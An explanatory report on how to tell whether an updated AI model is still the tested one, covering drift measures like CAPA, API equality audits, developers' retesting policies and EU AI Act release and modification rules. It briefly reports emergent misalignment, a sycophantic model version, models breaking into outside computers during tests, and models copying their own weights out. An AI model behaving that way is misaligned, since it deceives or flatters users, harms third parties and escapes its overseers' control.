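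One direct method is to compare capability profiles. Testers give each version a battery of questions of known difficulty and work out its level in four broad cognitive domains. They then add up the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss. Suppose the original scores 3.0, 2.5, 4.0 and 3.5, and the altered version scores 3.4, 2.5, 3.7 and 3.5. The distance between them is 0.4 + 0 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.7. Testers can instead use only the largest difference, here 0.4, to check that no single capability has moved too far.

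Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because successive changes in the same direction add up exactly, which is useful for a model like Composer. If each of 300 updates raised one capability by 0.01, no single step would look important, but the last version would be 3.0 away from the first. The measure shows this change only if the developer keeps comparing new versions with the one originally tested. If later updates undo earlier ones, the distance shrinks again, which seems right for judging whether an old test result still applies.

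The other direct method compares individual answers. Its measure is CAPA, or Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement, which Goel and other researchers devised. It uses multiple-choice questions and corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability that the two versions choose the same option. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the versions agree no more than unrelated models would, and −1 means complete disagreement.

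In a hypothetical case, version A of a model gets 80 out of 100 four-option questions right. The developer tries two updates, B and C, and each also gets 80 right.

| | A compared with B | A compared with C |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 78 | 60 |
| Only A right | 2 | 20 |
| Only the update right | 2 | 20 |
| Both wrong, with the same wrong answer | 18 | 0 |
| Observed agreement | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| CAPA | 0.88 | −0.15 |

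The expected agreement is the same in both columns. Two unrelated models would both be right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. They would both be wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and would then pick the same wrong option, out of three, a third of the time, which adds about 0.013. The expected agreement is therefore 0.653. For B, CAPA is (0.96 − 0.653) / 0.347, or about 0.88. For C it is slightly negative, so C agrees with A a little less than an unrelated model of equal accuracy would.

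A report that gave only accuracy would show 80% for all three versions. If the 20 questions that C newly gets wrong are all about drug doses, a hospital that chose A for its score is no longer getting the performance it paid for. A and C could also have identical capability profiles if their mistakes were spread across the difficulty levels in the same way.

Pacchiardi and colleagues nevertheless favour capability profiles for deciding whether a general-purpose model is new. They argue that because the AI Act defines such models by their wide range of abilities, only a broad change should make a new model. Individual answers also depend heavily on which questions the testers choose. In addition, CAPA works best with the probabilities a model assigns to each option, which outsiders may be unable to get. A simpler form uses only the chosen answers but predicts changes in behaviour less well.

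Their preference looks much less justified for reusing a safety result. A capability profile describes what a model can do, so it may miss emergent misalignment, which is a change in what the model tends to do. The insecure-code version of GPT-4o might have had almost the same profile as the original. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognize this gap and suggest adding a profile of tendencies, but leave the details to future work.

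They also define the model narrowly. Better prompts, added tools and different ways of sampling words do not count as changes to the model, even if they improve performance, but rounding the weights to fewer digits does count. This is a defensible way to decide whether the *model* is new, but a buyer who wants to rely on an old test result also has to consider the prompt and the tools.

### Shortcuts, and the missing threshold

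Testing every altered model thoroughly is expensive, so Pacchiardi and colleagues consider proxies: the money or computing power spent on a change, the amount and variety of the training data, or the number of weights affected. A regulator could get these from a developer's records without running any tests. EU guidance already uses one such proxy to identify new models, with a threshold of a third of the original training compute.

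Whether a proxy predicts changes in behaviour is something researchers have to find out by experiment. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe how:

1. Choose one method of alteration, such as rounding the weights.
2. Apply it in varying strengths to several models, for example with 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight.
3. Measure how far each capability profile moves.
4. If the strength of the alteration predicts the movement well enough, convert a limit on movement into a limit on strength.

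This could work for rounding, which is fairly uniform, but it looks less promising for fine-tuning. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* used the same training recipe for secure and insecure code within each model family. A proxy that counted only examples or computing power would give both models nearly the same score, although one was misaligned and the other was a control. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that removing an ability is much easier than adding one, so the same amount of training can have a small or a large effect depending on its direction. Judged by compute alone, the job-applicant version of Model M, at 0.1% of the original, would look trivial.

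*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that models' internal activity on the evaluation questions, measured before any narrow fine-tuning, partly predicted how well aligned their answers would be afterwards. A developer might one day use such signals to decide which models or questions need the closest retesting, but this would require access to the models' internals.

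Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for either the direct measures or the proxies. They consider it mostly a policy choice, since there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. Choosing a threshold also requires data they did not have on how many altered models each option would classify as new. A threshold of zero would be useless, because a model that picks its words partly at random differs slightly from itself between runs. Beyond that, the right threshold depends on the consequences of crossing it. A distance that justifies rerunning a cheap automated test might be far too small to justify making a developer redo all its paperwork.

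Ideally, a developer could promise before release that a given amount of further training would change the model's behaviour only within a set limit. Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no technique for this and doubted that one would appear soon, so for now someone has to examine the model after the change.

### Checking from the outside

Customers can also check whether a model has changed, even if they can see only its answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats whether two versions are the same as a standard statistical problem. The customer collects answers to a set of prompts from a reference version and from the service being checked, then tests whether both batches of answers could plausibly have come from the same source.

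The method compares answers to the same prompt position by position and counts how often they match. Suppose two answers from the old version match in 24% of positions on average, as do two answers from the new version, but an old answer and a new one match in only 18%. The distance between the versions is then 0.24 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.12. To check whether this could be chance, the customer mixes the two batches, splits them at random many times and recalculates the distance each time. If random splits rarely give a distance as large as 0.12, the versions probably differ.

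Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered themselves, by rounding the weights or adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. With 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, but it detected the mildest rounding much less often. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps. Training on computer code changed the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles enough for the test to detect, which fits the evidence that the effects of fine-tuning are hard to confine to one subject.

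"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports a summer 2024 audit of 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models. Because Meta publishes the weights, the researchers could run the original models for comparison. Eleven services gave detectably different answers, but only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimization that would alter the answers. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Together AI, which co-author Percy Liang co-founded, passed every test; the paper discloses the connection and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

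A service can fail the test without having become worse. The distance between two versions accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the difference between their programming scores. The test can also miss rare behaviour. If an update made a model give a dangerous answer once in 1,000 requests, a batch of 250 answers would have only a 22% chance of containing one. The method is best used as a cheap way to alert the customer that the old test report may no longer apply and that a proper retest is due.

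It also needs something to compare with. Nobody outside the developer has the weights of a closed model like M, so a customer would have to save a batch of answers on the day of the original test. An alias user who had done this on 1 March and repeated it each month would have had a good chance of noticing the new weights of 20 June within weeks.

Later methods can learn more from each answer if the auditor has more access. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method by Zhu and other researchers, who take one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from their own copy of the model. They calculate where the service's choice of words ranks among the copy's probabilities. If the two are the same model, the ranks should be evenly spread. *DiFR* itself focuses on verification using the random seed, the starting number that determines a computer's "random" choices. An auditor who knows the seed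 can check a particular answer against a trusted copy instead of relying only on overall patterns, but the operator has to cooperate.

Cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer would be stronger still, but Gao and colleagues concluded that such methods were far too slow for large language models. They cited a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model.

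### When developers promise to test again

The largest developers publish policies on when they will assess a model for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. These policies include triggers for retesting a changed model, and most of these depend on what the model can do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to a new or updated deployment that has a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" if no existing safeguards report covers its risks. Its examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". (A distilled model is one trained to imitate a larger model.) Significant changes in how OpenAI offers a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, can also count. OpenAI was still applying the framework in August 2026, when *Responding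 to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in its upcoming model Astra.

The trigger for incremental updates is slightly circular, because OpenAI would need to test an update to discover that the increase in capability was unexpectedly large. Under a footnote, if OpenAI has found that a model is below its "High" capability threshold, fine-tuned, distilled or quantized versions of it ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. The exemption doesn't cover versions of models above that threshold, so it becomes less useful as models improve.

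OpenAI's capability tests are also less sensitive to small updates than most. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it. A new system prompt or a change in politeness shouldn't affect the results much. OpenAI still treats any one-time result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use the same model.

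Anthropic relies more on a fixed schedule. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a risk report covering all its publicly deployed models every three to six months, rather than with each release. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed. A model used only inside the company can also require an analysis, within 30 days of Anthropic finding that it could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. If a model is continually updated, a fixed schedule ensures that many small changes are eventually reviewed, even if none of them would have triggered a review on its own.

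*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organization METR, lists Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 among twelve such policies. Under that version, Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model at its first external deployment, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which is voluntary and helps providers show compliance with the AI Act, has a broader trigger. For models with systemic risk, the most capable class, a provider has to update its safety report when it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. Further training, new tools or a change in the model's tendencies can be enough. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it should finish updating the report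 before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, it should also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The Code also lets a provider do less work on a model if it can show that the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. This provision appears in METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for developers, under the heading "Similarly safe or safer models". It is the second premise again, and the provider must prove it.

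If M is a frontier model, the prompt edit of 15 April would probably trigger nothing under these policies. OpenAI or Google DeepMind would have to reassess the model after the new weights of 20 June only if they improved its abilities enough, while Anthropic would cover them in its next periodic report. The replacement of 20 December would count as a new frontier model under OpenAI's policy. The customer's fine-tune of 1 September would most likely trigger nothing under any of the three policies, even if it made the model rank job applicants unfairly, because learning to rank applicants doesn't make a model better at building weapons.

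## When an AI model is first placed on the market

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind chose their own triggers for retesting a model and can revise them. Under EU law, most of a developer's duties depend on an event that legislators have defined, "placing on the market". The EU's AI Act, which has applied in stages since February 2025, takes the term from older legislation on physical products such as machinery. Article 3(9) to (11) contains three linked definitions:

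- *Making available on the market* means supplying an AI system or general-purpose model commercially, for distribution or use in the EU, whether or not anyone pays.
- *Placing on the market* means making it available there for the first time.
- *Putting into service* means supplying an AI system for first use directly to its deployer (the organisation that will use it), or starting to use one's own system, for its intended purpose.

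A supplier can make a product available millions of times but place it on the market only once, so the release date depends on what counts as one product. Only systems can be put into service. A system is a finished application, such as a chatbot or recruiting tool, and a model is the component inside it that produces the answers.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list ways a developer can place a model on the market, including offering it through an API, uploading it to a public repository, copying it onto a customer's computers or building it into a chatbot or phone app. Only the first time a developer does this in the EU counts, so the model may already have been on sale in the United States for months.

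A customer's actions can set that date. A developer may supply a model to a firm outside the EU, which then builds it into a system that it sells in the EU. The Commission considers the model placed on the market when the system goes on sale, and treats the developer as the model's provider. If the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU, the firm becomes the provider instead.

From the date a model is placed on the market, its provider needs technical documentation, information for businesses that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed 10²⁵ operations. This duty can start much earlier than the others, possibly before training has finished, because developers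 plan their computing in advance.

### Units, versions and whole models

The Commission's Blue Guide, a general handbook on EU product rules, treats each physical unit as placed on the market separately. If stricter rules start in 2027 and a manufacturer supplies one washing machine in 2026 and an identical one in 2028, only the later machine has to meet them. This is sensible for goods because the manufacturer can still alter a machine it hasn't sold, but it makes little sense for an online model, since no customer receives a unit. The closest equivalent is probably each customer's first access, but then identical weights would have thousands of release dates.

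Software makers have a different method under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the cybersecurity of hardware and software. The European Commission announced non-binding guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026 in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a maker places standalone software on the market when it has finished manufacturing it and first supplies it commercially in the EU. Later downloads of the same version only make it available again, so every copy of a version has the same date of placement on the market.

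Under this method, a later version gets a new date only if it is a substantial modification, so a program first sold in 2028 would normally keep that date through years of bug fixes. However, if a maker offers variants with different components, settings or functions, each variant is a separate product.

The European Commission treats a general-purpose model as one product throughout its life, starting from the large pre-training run that gives it its general abilities. Any later changes made by the provider, or by someone else on its behalf, count as part of the same model, both before and after release. The Commission chose this broad approach because developers round weights, merge models and train models on each other's output, which makes it hard to distinguish one model from the next.

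Under the Commission's stricter consultation draft, a provider's own modifications, including fine-tuning, could have created a new model, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. Under the final text, these modifications do not create a new model. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) interprets the final text the same way, with the pre-training run as the central concept. A separate test applies to changes made by another company.

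Product names therefore don't determine whether two systems count as the same model. If all five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year came from one pre-training run, they were one model with one release date. Two products with different names could also be the same model if their developer made both by further training the same base model.

Counting this way is practical for a model that changes every five hours, because its provider doesn't have to place a new model on the market hundreds of times. The provider must still keep the documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, continue assessing the risks. But a developer could train an old model further for years, until it had abilities nobody tested at launch, and still keep the original date. Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed measuring how much a model's behaviour had changed, but the Commission doesn't use such a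 measure for a provider's own changes.

The guidelines are not binding either. The European Commission says in its answers to common questions that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so most providers will presumably follow them until a court disagrees.

### Software that users only reach online

The version method would suit Model M's snapshots quite well, but the Cyber Resilience Act generally covers only software that users download, install or otherwise receive so that they can run it themselves. Users access most leading models remotely, and the models run only on computers belonging to the developer or its partners. Open-weight models are closer to ordinary software, though free open-source releases have their own rules.

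The Cyber Resilience Act also covers remote data processing that a product's maker designs or is responsible for, if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it. A downloaded chat app can't answer a question without the model in the data centre, so the Act might cover the model when someone uses it through the app but not when they use it through the website. The Commission may publish guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act fit together, according to Orrick.

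### Previews, comparison sites and live tests

M's developer opened the model to 20 firms seven weeks before the public launch. If any of them was in the EU, this appears to have already counted as placing the model on the market under the wording of the AI Act, because the definition includes free supply and sets no minimum number of customers. The European Commission also considers a model placed on the market when its developer first makes it available to another business in the EU that builds on it.

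The developer would reply that M was unfinished and that the firms were helping to test it. In CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the information-systems professor Daniel Schnurr describes private previews as a way to learn about specialised needs that are hard to reproduce in other tests. That is true, but a firm can test M and use it for its clients' work on the same day. The more the firms relied on M in their business, the weaker the developer's argument.

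Arena is a public website where visitors compare the answers of different models and vote for the better one. Developers often put new models on such sites before release. Anyone can take part, so this is hardly private testing, but visitors in a blind comparison can't choose a particular model or build a product on it. A provider is also defined as someone who places a model on the market under their own name or trademark, so a developer that submitted a model to Arena under a code name could claim that it had not yet done so. This claim seems weak if the model stays there for months and many people use it for their own questions.

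A/B tests, like Cursor's on Composer, take place inside a product that is already on sale. If the new version comes from the same pre-training run as the old one, the model is already on the market under the Commission's approach. If the developer has trained the new version from scratch, the test may give the public its first access to a new model, perhaps without the users knowing.

A regulator could regard an A/B test of a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, as either research on a future version or use of a modified system. If it took the second view, the provider might need a new conformity assessment before starting the test.

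### The exemption for research and testing

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing or development of systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks up the latest amendments, shows that this wording is still in force. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which Article 3(57) defines as temporarily testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation.

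High-risk systems have an official route for such tests under Article 60. The provider draws up a test plan, registers the test, accepts supervision by the authorities and obtains the informed consent of the people involved. In return, the test does not count as placing the system on the market. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) opened this route to AI in more kinds of regulated product. General-purpose models still have no equivalent. A recruiting company can try out a new tool on real applicants under Article 60. If the developer of the model inside the tool runs its own test, it has no obligations unless a court regards the test as placing the model on the market, in which case all the obligations apply.

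People disagree about how much outside testing the exemption should cover. Supporters of a narrow exemption can point out that legislators expressly excluded real-world tests from it, and that bad advice from a test version can hurt people as much as bad advice from a finished product. A broad exemption would also let a developer call its model a preview for as long as it liked.

On the other hand, real users find faults that a developer's own tests miss. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o looked good in testing, and user feedback later helped to expose the problem. If any use by outsiders triggered the full set of duties, developers might test less before launch and leave the public to discover the problems. The wording also offers some support for this side. The definition of real-world testing concerns a *system* with an *intended purpose*, and a general-purpose model is not a system and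 has no single purpose. Read literally, the exclusion might not apply to models at all, though it would be strange if legislators had meant to give the most capable models the most freedom in testing.

Falling outside the exemption also has a limited effect by itself. It brings a test within the Act, but most duties for general-purpose models fall on someone who has placed one on the market, so few of them would apply if the test was not a commercial supply. Whether they apply therefore depends mainly on what counts as supply. The purpose of the test seems a poor guide to that, because companies learn from customers after launch as well. What the testers get would be a better guide. People who are paid to look for faults in a model are not its customers, but firms that run their business on it probably are.

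In the CERRE paper, Schnurr asks the Commission's AI Office to settle the boundary in guidance. Schnurr recommends against strict limits on testing with real users but adds that tests should not expose people to harm. CERRE is a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in where the boundary is set, gave support or input to the paper's series, though CERRE states that its research is independent.

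### Models that never leave the company

On an ordinary reading of "supply", a developer that uses a model only internally, even for months, has not placed it on the market, because nobody else has received it. "Putting into service" includes a company's own use, but the term applies only to AI systems, not to models.

In its list of examples, the European Commission nevertheless counts a model as placed on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. This is based on recital 97, in the Act's introductory text, under which the obligations do not apply to a model used for purely internal processes that meet neither condition, unless the model has systemic risk.

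"Essential" is hard to define. CERRE gives the example of a back-office model that gradually comes to support a service for customers. No one decides to release it, and it may not become essential on any particular day. An unreleased model that writes the code for a company's public chatbot could be another case. The Commission's view makes sense as policy, because a powerful model can affect outsiders without being on sale. But it stretches the meaning of "supply", and a court might not accept it.

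### Harm done during tests

In 2026, models from several developers broke into outside companies' computers during cybersecurity tests, and in November California sued OpenAI over one such attack. The victims weren't using the model, so it made no difference to them whether it was already on sale. A law whose duties begin at release can do little about such an accident if the model is still in development.

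The AI Act's exemption might even cover the test. If the testers meant to keep the model inside a simulated network and made a mistake, they were arguably not testing in real-world conditions, even though the test caused real damage. But the exemption only removes duties under the AI Act. Article 2(8) requires testers to comply with other EU law, and national laws on computer crime and negligence don't depend on a release date. Under product liability law, however, a developer may have a defence if it never marketed the product.

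The European Commission expects providers of models with systemic risk to assess those risks continuously over the model's whole life, which it defines as starting with pre-training. It also expects them to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases in which a model copies its own weights out of the company. These expectations are hard to reconcile with an exemption for everything before release. One way to reconcile them is to read the rules as requiring a provider to have assessed the earlier risks by the time it places the model on the market. That reading would still not cover a model that its developer abandons after it causes harm in testing.

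### What an earlier date is worth

When new rules start, legislators usually give products already on the market more time to comply, or exempt them. The table shows the main transitional rules in the AI Act, based on the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The Act's bans on certain practices apply separately.

| What is on the market | Cut-off date | Treatment if it was there before the cut-off |
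|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | 2 August 2025 | The provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply |
| System that generates text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | The provider had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output |
| High-risk system for a listed use, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 | Exempt unless its design changes significantly after the cut-off |
| High-risk system in a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 | Exempt unless its design changes significantly after the cut-off |
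| High-risk system intended for public authorities | As for other high-risk systems | Operators must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |

Legislators postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. As a result, the Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

For a general-purpose model, an early release date spares the provider up to two years of compliance work and any risk of a fine during that time. The Commission can fine a provider 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that enforcement began on 2 August 2026. A provider with an older model therefore has one year in which only its competitors can be fined.

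The extra time covers the model's entire life. A developer that released a model in July 2025 can keep training it and selling the results under the same August 2027 deadline, provided that it doesn't start a new pre-training run. The European Commission also doesn't expect providers to retrain these older models if, for example, some information about the training data is no longer available, but providers have to disclose and justify such cases. Clifford Chance interprets the rules to mean that another company that significantly changes the same model gets no extra time for its modified version.

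High-risk systems keep their early market date only while their design stays much the same. The European Parliament and Council also departed from the Blue Guide's method by letting a company that lawfully supplies one unit before the cut-off keep supplying units of the same type and model afterwards, as long as the design is unchanged. A company that launches a recruiting tool in November 2027 could therefore sell it to private employers for years without a conformity assessment, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 needs one from the start.

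This exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid improving the product. It is probably less useful for an online tool, because few companies can leave one unchanged for long. Still, it is odd that a provider can retrain a general-purpose model as much as it likes and keep its original market date, while a significant change to a hiring tool built on that model ends the tool's exemption.

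Transitional rules can also change whether a developer wants a preview to count as placing the model on the market. A developer that opened a preview to European firms on 20 July 2025 and launched the model publicly on 20 September would want the preview to count, because its deadline would then be August 2027. A developer that opened its preview in September 2025 would not want it to count, because it would then owe the documentation and the copyright policy immediately. Regulators should therefore be wary of any test that depends mainly on how the developer describes the preview.

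### Dating Model M

M has at least two plausible release dates, and under one method it may have none. The version method appears here only for comparison, because the Cyber Resilience Act would not normally cover a model that customers use online.

| Method | First release of M | Later events that get a new date |
|---|---|---|
| By unit | None, or a different date for each customer | Each new customer, if access counts as a unit |
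| By version | 1 March 2026 | The replacement of 20 December, and the new weights of 20 June if they are a substantial modification |
| By model | 10 January 2026 if the preview counts, otherwise 1 March | The replacement of 20 December |

Under the version method, the date is probably 1 March, because the maker must have finished the product and a preview suggests that it hasn't. The new weights of 20 June are harder to classify. They look like an update because they replaced the old weights behind the alias. But the developer kept selling the old weights as a snapshot, and the Commission treats variants sold side by side as separate products.

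Under the model method, the release date of the December replacement depends on how the developer made it. A new pre-training run produces a new model with its own release date. If the developer had instead kept training M's old weights and called the result a new generation, its release date would still be in January or March.

M came too late for the extra time given to older general-purpose models, so its provider had to comply from the first day. The chatbot built on M was on the market before August 2026 and had until 2 December 2026 to mark its output. The customer that fine-tuned M to rank job applicants is in the best position. Using the tool counts as putting a high-risk system into service, even if the customer never sells it. If the customer started using it in September 2026, before the cut-off of 2 December 2027, it stays exempt until it significantly changes the tool's design.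 The retirement of M's original weights could force it to make such a change.

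## When a change makes a new model in law

The exemption for the customer's recruiting tool and the release date of M both last only until a big enough change. EU law has two different methods for deciding what counts as one. For high-risk systems such as recruiting tools, the test concerns the effect of the change. For general-purpose models that another company has altered, the European Commission mostly counts the computing power used to make the alteration.

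### Substantial modification in the AI Act

Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change to a system is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

1. It happens after the provider has placed the system on the market or put it into service.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system has to pass before release.
3. It either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modifies the intended purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

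A substantially modified system counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment, though the provider can reuse old tests for anything the change did not affect. A customer or other company that makes the change becomes the provider of the modified system, and the original provider must give it the information and technical access it needs. These rules will start to matter in December 2027, when the first of the postponed high-risk duties apply.

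The definition doesn't mention the size of the change or the part of the system involved. CERRE sorts possible changes into four groups: changes to the model, such as fine-tuning; changes to the system around it, such as new tools or a prompt that unlocks new abilities; changes to safeguards, such as filters; and organisational changes, such as new arrangements for human oversight. Because human oversight is one of the legal requirements, a company could in principle substantially modify a system by withdrawing the staff who check its decisions, without changing the software.

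"Affects" is the most troublesome word in the definition, because an improvement also affects compliance. CERRE reads the definition to mean that a change can qualify if the system afterwards meets the requirements "to a different degree" and its risks change as a result. The Blue Guide's general test for physical products is a little narrower, because it requires a change in the nature of the hazard or a higher level of risk. The narrower test seems better as policy, because nobody should need a new assessment just for making a tool more accurate. But a tool can become more accurate on average while becoming less accurate for older applicants, and the provider won't know without testing.

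### Five changes to a recruiting tool

CERRE applies the definition to a hypothetical retailer that buys a tool for screening job applications. The vendor has had the tool assessed for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs. The table shows five unplanned changes and how the definition seems to apply to each. CERRE considers the first change likely to be substantial and leaves the rest open, so the other verdicts are only one reading of the text.

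| Change | Intended purpose | Compliance | Substantial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the tool to assess employees for promotion, with attendance data and video analysis | New | Probably affected | Yes |
| The retailer uses it for all its vacancies | Wider, but still recruitment | Nobody has tested it for the other jobs | Probably |
| The retailer retrains it on the last 12 months of applications | Same | Affected if errors shift between groups | Depends on the results |
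| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off, using the vendor's settings page | Same | Possibly affected | Probably not, if the vendor assessed that range of settings |
| The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version | Same | Accuracy changes significantly | Probably |

The extension to all vacancies is a close case. Ranking candidates for a management job is still recruitment, so the tool remains within the same use on the Act's high-risk list. CERRE wants official guidance on how far a purpose can widen within one listed use. But the definition refers to the purpose "for which the AI system has been assessed", and the vendor had this tool assessed against a profile for entry-level work. Under that wording, the retailer has probably changed the tool's purpose.

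Swapping the model doesn't change the tool's purpose, name or screens, but the vendor's evidence on accuracy and bias came from the old model. Unless the vendor had planned for the swap, it would be hard to argue that compliance was unaffected. If the tool calls an alias, the developer of the underlying model can cause the same problem by pointing the alias to new weights without the vendor's knowledge, and the definition applies no matter who changed the system. Calling a snapshot prevents this only until the developer retires the snapshot. Anthropic's minimum notice of 60 days leaves little time to choose a replacement and repeat a conformity assessment.

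Another of CERRE's cases involves a change that is harmless in the system where it occurs. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' surgical risk. A second system uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set the threshold for alarms on the ward. The provider of the risk estimator updates it with data from a larger group of patients, as planned in the original assessment, and it becomes more accurate for the elderly. But "high risk" now describes a different group of patients from the one the makers of the other two systems used in testing. The ward alarm may get worse although nobody has changed it. Article 3(23) applies to one system at a time, so there may be no substantial modification anywhere in the hospital.

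### Why the definition doesn't fit general-purpose models

A general-purpose model does not fit this definition in at least three ways. It is a model, not a system. It has no initial conformity assessment to compare later versions with. It also has no single intended purpose, so it is hard to say when its purpose has changed. For example, a model that a developer has made much better at chemistry is still for answering questions.

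A chatbot built on such a model is a system, but CERRE points out that it usually lacks an assessed starting point too. Article 25(1)(c) matters more for chatbots. Under this rule, anyone who makes an ordinary system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even without a technical change. In CERRE's example, a company uses a carefully written prompt to have a general-purpose system turn batches of CVs into a ranked shortlist. This makes the company the provider of a high-risk recruiting tool, although the model's weights are unchanged.

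The legal result is harder to determine when a system's purpose changes gradually. For example, a company might give all its staff a general assistant, which people in the HR department start using to summarise CVs. Later some of them ask it for tables comparing candidates' skills and degrees, though they still do the ranking themselves and nobody decided to build a recruiting tool. If the threshold for a change of purpose is low, thousands of ordinary employers could become providers of high-risk systems by accident, which CERRE thinks would conflict with the Act's aim of proportionate regulation. If the threshold is high, an employer could avoid the rules by never writing down what the assistant is for. Assistants that can plan and use tools make the problem worse, because they might take up a high-risk task as one step in a larger job without being asked.

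The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification partly answer this question. According to the legal newsletter datalawgy, in *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a provider that presents a system as broadly applicable, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, would be taken to intend those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples promoted them. This approach would give general-purpose systems an intended purpose so wide that hardly any later change could go beyond it. A change would then meet the definition mainly by affecting compliance. The draft was open for public consultation until 23 June 2026, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

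### One third of the original compute

Under the Commission's separate rule for general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's main indicator of a significant change is that the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

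Suppose Model M took 3 × 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train, so the threshold is a third of that, or 10²⁵. The customer that fine-tuned M with 0.1% of the original compute used 3 × 10²² operations and would have needed over 300 times as much to reach the threshold. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach it.

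A modifier often can't do this calculation because it doesn't know how much compute the original model used. Developers must record this in the documentation they keep for the authorities, but the European Commission's list of what they must tell their business customers doesn't include it. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that there is a fallback threshold for companies that can't be expected to know or estimate the figure. According to the law firm Freshfields, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose at 10²³ operations and that it has systemic risk at 10²⁵.

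| Compute used for the original | Threshold if the modifier knows this | Threshold if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ (systemic risk) | 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 9 × 10²⁴ (no systemic risk) | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² |

The fallback is therefore stricter than the normal rule, and sometimes far stricter. For the smaller model in the table, a modifier that doesn't know the original figure reaches the threshold with a ninetieth of the compute needed under the normal rule, or about 0.4% of the compute used in the original training. So modifiers have good reason to ask the developer for the figure, or at least to estimate it from the number of weights and the amount of training data.

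A company that crosses the threshold must document only its own changes and any new training data, not the whole model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that if the original model has systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, so the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce those risks.

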